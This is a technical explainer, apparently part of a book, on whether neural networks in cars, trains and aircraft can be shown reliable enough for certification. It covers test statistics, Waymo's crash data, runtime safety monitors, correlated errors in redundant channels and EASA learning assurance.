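If a network completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the results support, at 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most about 3/*n*. A network with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. The probability that this particular network is good enough also depends on what engineers knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the network fails once and about 6.3/*n* if it fails twice.

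A test on 10,000 images with no failures therefore supports a failure probability of at most 3 in 10,000 per image. At that rate, a system that processes ten camera images a second could still give a wrong answer about every six minutes. The next table applies the rule to the failure rates that the FAA allows for large aircraft.

| Failure condition | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 100 systems |
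|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |

Premise 5 is clearly right about the first two rows but wrong about the last. A manufacturer with a large test fleet could do the testing required in the third row.

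### The classic calculations for software and cars

The best-known statement of the problem for software is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

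Engineers normally repair a program when it fails, so the two NASA researchers also asked whether the improvement from one repair to the next could predict the final failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

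Testing faster than real time helps only if the system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could reach the target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to check whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. At ten images a second, three billion hours comes to about 10¹⁴ images. If one processor could run a network on 10,000 images a second (an invented figure), a thousand processors would process them all in about four months. But engineers would first need 10¹⁴ independent images, each labelled with the right answer. At one second per image, the labelling would take one person more than three million years.

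The usual target for cars is the record of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that record. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
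| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the car's is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/*n* rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The required distance grows quickly as the car's safety record gets closer to a human driver's. Showing that a car causes only 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

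Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. Still, the target for cars is much easier to meet than the one for aircraft. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers have one death in about 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aircraft target of one in a billion hours.

### What the rule assumes

These figures are minimums, because they assume ideal tests. Successive video frames, for example, are not independent. A detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. Suppose the 10,000 images come from 20 landings, with 500 frames each. If all the frames from a landing pass or fail together, the engineers have in effect run only 20 trials, which support only the claim that the failure probability is at most about 14%.

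The frames are usually only partly related. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per landing and *r* is the correlation between failures in the same landing. With *r* = 0.1, the 10,000 images count as about 200 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1.5%. Engineers can avoid this mistake by counting landings instead of frames, but then they have far fewer trials.

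The test conditions also have to match those in use. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the probability of each input in operation. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use it to define a network's generalisation error:

*G* = the sum of *O(x)* over every input *x* that the network gets wrong

where *O(x)* is the probability of *x* in operation. For a network that classifies images, this is the probability of failure on a random image. A test measures it only if the test images follow the same profile.

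Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 test images are night scenes, but the car does 30% of its driving at night. Those 100 images can only show that the failure probability at night is below about 3%. Since night driving is 30% of the total, the limit for all driving is about 0.9%, which is 30 times the 0.03% limit from the simple rule. A test with no night images would provide no evidence about night driving.

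Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used and the data the system receives in operation. It can also develop after approval, as new kinds of scooter appear, road markings change or the camera lens gets scratched. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for every argument based on experience in use.

Labels are another weak point. A test counts how often the network disagrees with the label, so it misses any error that the network and the labeller share. This can easily happen with a pedestrian half hidden by a van, because people who overlook such pedestrians in the test images have probably overlooked them in the training images too. If the network is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is also wrong. Therefore

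P(network wrong) ≤ P(network disagrees with label) + P(label wrong).

If one label in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 test images with no disagreement between network and label support a failure probability of at most about 1.3 in 1,000. More images with labels of the same quality could not bring this bound below 1 in 1,000.

The rule also applies only to the network that was tested. Retraining can correct one mistake and introduce another, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Engineers can run stored images through the new network in a few hours, but they cannot replay miles driven on the road, because a car that brakes differently would have met different situations.

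Reusing a test set raises the chance that a faulty network passes by luck. A network that fails on 3 images in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 10,000-image test. If a team trains 20 such networks, and each makes its mistakes on different images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team might then submit that one in good faith. Putting a separate group in charge of the test images, as the landing project did, makes this less likely.

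### Generalisation bounds

Engineers usually have many more training images than test images, so it would help if good performance in training counted as evidence. The 3/*n* rule does not apply to training images, because training fits the weights to them. A generalisation bound corrects for this by allowing for every network that training could have produced.

Suppose there are *M* possible networks. One whose failure probability is above *p* has a chance of at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting all *n* images right. The chance that any such network among the *M* does so is therefore at most *M* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

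*p* ≈ (3 + ln *M*)/*n*.

If engineers fix the network before they see the images, *M* is 1, ln *M* is 0, and the formula becomes 3/*n*.

The small stripe detector has 14 weights. If each takes up 32 bits, there are 2⁴⁴⁸ possible detectors and ln *M* is about 311. A detector that got 10,000 training images right would have a failure probability of at most about 3.1%. For a network with a million weights, ln *M* is about 22 million. Even if it got a million training images right, the formula would give a limit of 22, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 3 in 10,000 would take about 74 billion images.

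The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst of all *M* networks, while training tends to find much better ones. Researchers have found tighter bounds by giving more weight to the networks that training is likely to produce. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an upper bound of about 16% on the error of a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups, when its measured error was about 3%. Most earlier bounds for such networks exceeded 100%, so this was an advance, but a safety assessor would learn more from testing the network on a modest number of images not used in training. All these bounds also assume that the images the network receives in use come from the same distribution as the training images.

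### Counting evidence from development

Assessors usually know how engineers built a system as well as how it performed in tests, and Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. The usual method starts from a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. Nobody has a well-founded prior in that much detail, and Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing one for convenience can make the result dangerously optimistic.

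Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

Suppose the required failure probability is *q* = 1 in 10,000, and the assessor has confidence θ = 0.9 that the true value is at most ε = 1 in 100,000. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above *q*, where an unacceptable network is most likely to pass. After *n* passes, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is

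θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

For 10,000 passes this comes to 0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368), or about 96%. Under the 3/*n* rule, reaching 95% would take 30,000 passes. With an initial confidence of 50%, the same 10,000 passes would give 71%.

The method does not help much with a target failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Even if the assessor were 90% confident that the system would never fail, a million hours without failure would raise confidence in meeting the target only to 90.01%. Nearly all that confidence would still come from the assessor's opinion of the development work.

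Testing is better at predicting the near future. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system will never fail, and it has run for *n* hours without a failure. It then has at least a 97.4% chance of running for another *n* hours without one, and at least a 99.6% chance for another *n*/10 hours, however unreliable it might be if the assessor is wrong. An authority could therefore start with a small fleet and enlarge it in steps. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which operators begin with restrictions and relax them as confidence grows.

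The 90% is hard to justify for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues divide the generalisation error into three parts and link each to a stage of development. The first is the error that no classifier could avoid, for instance because people disagree about the right label. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture. The third is the gap between that network and the one training produced. Better data, design and training can reduce these errors, but engineers have little experience judging how much confidence this work justifies. Confidence that a camera network is perfect would be especially hard to defend, because camera networks nearly always fail some tests. The published theorems also assume independent trials, a fixed network and an unchanging operational profile.

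### Simulating rare events more often

A simulator can make rare situations common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus in heavy rain on one drive in 100,000, and the car fails to stop in 1% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would need 10 million drives, on average, to produce one such failure, but a simulator that includes the situation in every drive would need only 100.

Importance sampling puts the situation in half of the simulated drives and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts as

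(probability in real driving) / (probability in the simulator) = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

of a failure. In 10,000 simulated drives, engineers would expect about 50 failures. These count as 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001 of a failure, and dividing by 10,000 drives gives the correct rate of one in 10 million. The simulation needed a thousand times fewer drives and produced 50 failures to study.

The estimate depends on how often engineers assume the situation occurs. If it occurs on one drive in 10,000 rather than one in 100,000, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate. As with proofs that use a simulator, the images also have to be realistic, and someone has to think of the dangerous situation or find it with a search program. Importance sampling therefore works best for hazards that engineers already know about and can measure.

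### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning statistical tests into a formal certificate. An authority would first publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then use sampling to show that the network's failure probability is below that limit. This requires only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size and for those whose weights are secret.

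The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many copies of one image, each slightly altered at random, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these values follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images of the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

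The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, it is √(ln 100 / 2*n*) for *n* images, or about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 images. Levy and Perl suggest certifying an emergency braking system to one in a billion and note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. The sample would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, because the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The 3/*n* rule, adjusted to 99% confidence, would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

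The bell curve allows RoMA to estimate probabilities far smaller than it could measure by counting failures, but these estimates depend on the curve's shape where there are no samples. One in a billion is six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand copies will rarely include anything beyond four. Suppose one copy in 100,000 falls in a small region where the network behaves differently. The samples would probably still fit the curve well, but the true failure rate could be 10,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA matched an exact count to within 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This agreement is useful, but it is far too coarse to check probabilities near one in a billion.

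The tools also start only from images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, that failure is not counted in the score. The braking example, which covers glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, illustrates the procedure but includes no measurements.

The proposal is stronger as a procedure than as a way to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. An authority would have to state publicly what failure rate it accepts and under which conditions, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the test. Developers could also rerun it automatically after each update, as Levy and Perl would require. The procedure would work just as well with a target of 1 in 1,000, which sampling can support.

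### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo now has the kind of mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical to collect before release, but it collected the miles after release, mostly with paying passengers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

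| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Differences this large are not due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The human figure for injury crashes includes an uncertain estimate of those that nobody reported to the police, but the airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same reduction. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference.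 TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

For deaths alone, Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 580 million miles would give a better than four-in-five chance of showing that they are safer than human drivers. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total in about a year and a half. The total is far below 11 billion miles because a large improvement is easier to detect than a small one.

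The record also combines many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Suppose Waymo released a new version every month. Each version would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes, three or four serious ones, and 0.2 deaths. A month is long enough to notice a large increase in injuries, but a version that doubled the risk of death would probably be replaced before anyone could tell.

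The figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), the company recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times. Some had passed ramp-closure signs. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. It changed its software and gradually resumed service from late July.

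Sataua reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It then issued two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

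The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still handle closed freeways badly, because an average over millions of miles provides very little evidence about situations that are rare in those miles. The three cars at Burlingame also show that a shared weakness can make several vehicles fail in the same place, so they are not three independent trials. None of these incidents caused a collision, so they would not appear in crash statistics.

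Waymo could gather better evidence by counting closures instead of miles. If one version of the software correctly handled 300 different freeway closures, chosen to represent those it will encounter, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that it fails on at most about 1% of closures. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 closures.

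## Building a safe system around an unproved network

If neither proof nor testing can show that a network fails rarely enough, engineers can still try to design the rest of the system so that the network's failures do no harm. Usually, a simpler component called a runtime monitor checks each action the network outputs, and a safe fallback takes over if the action fails the check. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the network.

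### Checking a proposed action

The Boeing 777 uses this pattern without a neural network. As Jackson, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control* (2021), its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design.

The general form is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers first work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller may act only while the system stays inside that region.

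For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller only has to brake. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the car needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop, or 35 metres for the earlier example of a car at 20 metres per second. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to start braking once the obstacle is within 37 metres, whatever the network proposes. (A real monitor would also allow for acceleration between checks.) This rule takes a few lines of code and its inputs have units, so engineers can trace it to a requirement and prove it correct.

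The fallback needs its own safety argument. A stopped train is usually safe, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Handing control to a human driver is also risky, because people who only supervise a machine lose concentration.

### Why perception is harder to check

The braking rule has the same weakness as the collision-avoidance table, because it relies on the distance it receives. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will let the car continue. Engineers using a Simplex design still have to trust perception, which is the hardest part of a self-driving car to verify.

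Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception but rejected the idea. A monitor has to be simple enough to verify, leave the car alone when there is no danger, and catch real dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own perception can't do all three.

Snow illustrates the conflict between making a safety monitor accurate and keeping it simple enough to verify. A LiDAR scanner measures distances by bouncing laser light off whatever is ahead, including snowflakes. Suppose the monitor brakes when more than 10% of the laser points are close. It will then miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. Lowering the threshold to 1% would let it catch the motorcycle, but it would also brake for snow. Software that separates snowflakes from solid objects would help, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

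### Evidence that a small program can check

Jackson and colleagues propose a design called certified control. Like the proof certificates for network verifiers, it relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main software, including any neural networks, has to send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main software can select readings but can't alter them.

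In the snow example, the main software removes the points it attributes to snowflakes and sends the rest. The monitor then checks three things:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend to the edges of the lane and from the bottom to the top of the area ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are small.

Each laser point is physical evidence that the straight line from the scanner to that point is empty. If the gaps between points are at most 10 centimetres across and 20 centimetres high (figures invented for illustration), any obstacle larger than that in both directions would block at least one of those lines. The point on that line would then be too close, and the monitor would reject the certificate. Nobody has to define a pedestrian or a lorry to make this argument.

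The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks, and used a solver to confirm the geometry for up to about 100 points. They also tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor let the car continue when the way was clear. They then changed the main software so that it wrongly removed plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

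The guarantee covers only the size of obstacles. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole could fit between the points. If the main software fails to produce a good certificate, the monitor will also stop a car that could safely continue.

Camera images are harder to check, because a pixel doesn't show that any part of the road is empty. Jackson and colleagues built a second monitor that checks whether proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and matched by bright edges in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected some certificates because the paint had faded or other cars were hiding the lines.

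*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied the idea to three German railway signs, one meaning stop and two permitting movement. The signs contain the same pair of shapes at different angles. After a neural network detects a sign, the monitor uses conventional image processing to look for two shapes of similar size at the correct angle. Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs.

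| Network | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Signs found without monitor | Signs found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The monitor removed nearly every false detection, and each check took less than a millisecond. This is valuable for signs that permit movement, because a false detection could send a train forward, while a rejected sign only delays it. But about half the signs went undetected, and the monitor does not guard against missed stop signs. Roßbach and Leuschel leave that problem to other safety measures.

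A camera certificate can support the claim that a sign is present, because the image contains the sign's shape. But when a car drives on, it relies on the claim that nobody is in the way. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, there is nothing to put in a certificate, and the rest of the image doesn't prove that the road is clear.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain answers

Another approach is to watch for signs that the network may be wrong. Nobody labels the images in operation, so a monitor has no known right answers (ground truth) to check against and has to look for errors indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes several ways to do this. A monitor can compare the network's answer with data from another sensor, the laws of physics, or the answers for earlier images. It can also examine the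 values inside the network.

The monitor's reaction time also matters. If a camera takes ten images a second and the monitor needs five inconsistent images before it reacts, a car moving at 20 metres per second will travel 10 metres in that time.

The network's confidence is a poor warning signal. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. One remedy is to divide the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For scores of 6, 2 and 0, dividing by 3 lowers the top probability from 98% to 71%. With this change, rejecting every answer with confidence below 60% removed much of the clothing and kept most of the digits.

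Other monitors record how the neurons respond to the training images and raise an alarm when a new image produces a different response. The stripe detector from earlier shows how much the details of such a monitor matter. For example, engineers might record how its three neurons respond to the two bright stripes and the plain picture.

| Picture | Neurons | On (1) or off (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright stripe | 12, 12, 0 | 1 1 0 |
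| Bright stripe at the edge | 0, 12, 12 | 0 1 1 |
| No stripe | 0, 0, 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Dark stripe (not recorded) | 0, 0, 12 | 0 0 1 |

A monitor that records only the range of each neuron raises no alarm for the dark stripe, because all three values lie between 0 and 12. A monitor that records on-off patterns does raise one, since 0 0 1 is new. To reduce false alarms, engineers can accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a single neuron. The dark stripe would then pass, because its pattern differs from 0 0 0 only in the last place.

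Range monitors help with verification because engineers can prove that the later layers give an acceptable output for every combination of values within the recorded ranges, without having to define a set of images. The proof applies as long as the monitor raises no alarm. But it doesn't establish that the values match the scene, and an image in which the network misses a pedestrian can still produce values well within the ranges.

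It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Valentin asks whether a monitor should reject a new combination of familiar features even if the network handles it well. For example, the training images might include rain by day and dry runways at night, but no rain at night. Rejecting every new combination would make the system useless in ordinary weather, while accepting them all would weaken the monitor. A network can also be wrong about a familiar image. These monitors can reduce the number of dangerous errors, but engineers have to measure by how much, and that measurement is subject to the statistical limits of testing.

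### Driverless freight trains

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a design for driverless freight trains on ordinary European tracks, and concluded that such trains can already be certified. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed tracks where obstacles are not a concern.

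Most of the design is conventional. A central controller calculates where the train would stop with its normal and emergency brakes, then decides which to use. Engineers can specify its behaviour completely, so assessors can approve it under the existing European railway standards. The signalling system keeps other trains away, so the obstacle detector only has to find things like people, fallen trees and cars on level crossings. The design uses neural networks only for perception, including obstacle detection and reading signals. For these parts, Peleska and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, a newer safety standard for autonomous products.

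The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. The limit is set at one such failure in ten million hours, partly because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The trains are also restricted to 120 kilometres per hour because nobody has published reliable error rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

To estimate a network's error rate, testers first analyse its weights to sort images into groups that the network processes in the same way. They then draw random images of obstacles until every known group has appeared. From many such runs, they estimate how often the network misses an obstacle and how common an undiscovered group could be. They add the two figures, cautiously assuming that the network misses every obstacle in the undiscovered group.

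In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) estimate how many images it takes to test every group at least once. They use the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. With ten equally common groups, the average is about 29 images. If one group contains only one in 1,000 obstacles, the average rises to about 1,000. Sorting the images into groups helps to show that the tests covered the whole network, but finding rare groups still takes many images. Peleska and colleagues tried the analysis only on handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

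The hazard calculation therefore assumes that each detection channel, a camera and its image-processing software, misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that no current method had an error rate below 2%. Two channels form a module, one using a neural network and the other perhaps conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

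Peleska and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. One module would then fail dangerously about 0.00013 times an hour (2/24 × 0.0016). This is more than 1,000 times the limit, so their design combines three modules and stops the train whenever the modules disagree.

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Average time between dangerous failures |
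|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 300 hours |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 7,500 hours |
| Two modules | 2.6 in a million | 4.7 million hours |
| Three modules | 4.1 in a billion | 2.9 billion hours |
| Limit | | 10 million hours |

In theory, three modules do almost 300 times better than the limit requires, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. However, a false alarm from one module can stop the train.

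### Whether the channels fail together

The result depends on multiplying six error rates of 4%, which is valid only if the six channels fail independently. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million only when their failures are unrelated. In general, for two channels with the same failure probability *p*,

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their failures. With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.6, the two fail together about 600 times in a million.

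Some obstacles are harder to detect than others, and this alone makes the channels' failures correlated. Suppose 10% of obstacles are hard to detect, perhaps because they are small or the same colour as the ground. Each channel misses 40% of these and none of the rest, so its overall error rate is 4%. Even if two channels fail independently within the hard group, they both miss 1.6% of all obstacles, ten times the 0.16% expected if their failures were independent across all obstacles.

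| | All obstacles equally hard | One in ten obstacles hard |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses | 4% | 4% |
| Two channels both miss | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| All six channels miss | 4.1 in a billion | 410 in a million |
| Average time between dangerous failures | 2.9 billion hours | 29,000 hours |

The train would now fail dangerously about 340 times as often as the limit allows, with exactly the same error rate for each channel.

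Peleska and colleagues propose a test for independence between the two channels. For each image, a program finds the pixels that led to each channel's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The researchers infer that channels relying on unrelated pixels will also miss obstacles independently, but this doesn't follow, because darkness can hide the wheels and the grille at the same time. They expect at least one channel to notice fog or snow and stop the train, but that doesn't help with an obstacle that is hard to see in a clear image. They also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, not against flaws left by training.

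Software engineers encountered this problem long before neural networks. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes theoretical work by Eckhardt and Lee showing that engineers cannot assume independence, and later work that identified gaps in the specification as a source of shared faults. Camera networks may be especially vulnerable to such faults because their tasks have no complete specification. Separate versions can still make a system more reliable, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

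In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) directly measured the correlation between the errors of different image networks. They trained networks to classify small pictures, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even between the most different networks, the correlation was close to 0.6. Training networks to make unrelated errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still not independent. These were small academic tasks on which errors were fairly common, so the 0.6 figure may not apply to a railway detector.

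Shared features may be part of the reason. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that classifiers with more features in common tended to share more mistakes. Using a different type of program doesn't guarantee independence either. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that, on tables of numbers, the errors of two neural networks were correlated with each other and with those of a simple linear model. Better networks may also have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this pattern in language models, but nobody has established that it holds for camera networks.

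Failures of a camera and a radar or LiDAR sensor are more plausibly independent than failures of several cameras, because the sensors respond to different physical properties. A dark coat at night can hide a person from a camera but not necessarily from LiDAR. Peleska and colleagues recommend mixing sensor types, although their calculation uses only cameras. Heavy snow can still impair several types of sensor at once, so engineers would also have to measure how often mixed sensors fail together.

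Given that measurement, redundancy saves much less testing. If engineers could assume that two channels fail independently, they could support a joint failure rate of one in a million by showing that each channel fails less than once in 1,000 cases. By the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, this takes about 3,700 failure-free images per channel. Without the assumption, they have to test the two channels together on about three million images. The freight train's whole detector may miss at most about 1.2 obstacles in a million, and demonstrating this would take 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each with two encounters a day, would need almost three and a half years.

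## What certification authorities accept instead of proof

Monitors and redundant channels make a system less dependent on any one network, but an assessor usually still has to judge whether the network is good enough. Aviation authorities have therefore begun to change the evidence they accept. EASA has developed a detailed scheme called learning assurance. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* traces the idea to EASA's studies with Daedalean, the company behind the landing aid.

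Learning assurance adapts development assurance to systems that learn from data. Under EASA's definition, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on inputs it was not trained on. An applicant can do all this without understanding the weights or proving anything about every possible image.

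### The W-shaped process

Engineers have to check a network twice, first as the training software produced it and again as it runs on the aircraft's computer. EASA therefore adds a second V to the V model of conventional development, making a W.

The engineers begin by describing who will use the system, for what, and under which conditions. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain and uses "operational design domain" (ODD) only for the network, whereas carmakers use ODD for the whole vehicle. The system might be meant for daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. The network's ODD needs more detail because the network receives pixels, not a visibility report. It might add ranges for brightness, contrast, the angle of the sun and the size of the runway in the image, and specify how common each value is. The engineers trace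 these parameters back to the system's operational domain where they can.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA sets such objectives without specifying how to meet them. They propose a five-step method that records both domains in tables. The method produced a more detailed ODD for a collision avoidance system than earlier attempts did. It covers only some of EASA's objectives, and collision avoidance is an easy case because its inputs are measured quantities.

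The next step is data management, in which the engineers write requirements for the data, such as how accurate the labels must be, and then verify the data against them. They can measure completeness against the ODD. Ten bands of distance, five of brightness, four kinds of weather and six runway surfaces give 1,200 combinations, which would require 12,000 images at ten per combination. Adding eight sun directions and five sideways offsets raises the total to 48,000 combinations and 480,000 images. An empty combination is a visible gap, much like a line of code that no test has run. But if nobody thought to list lorries parked beside the runway, the data can look complete without containing one.

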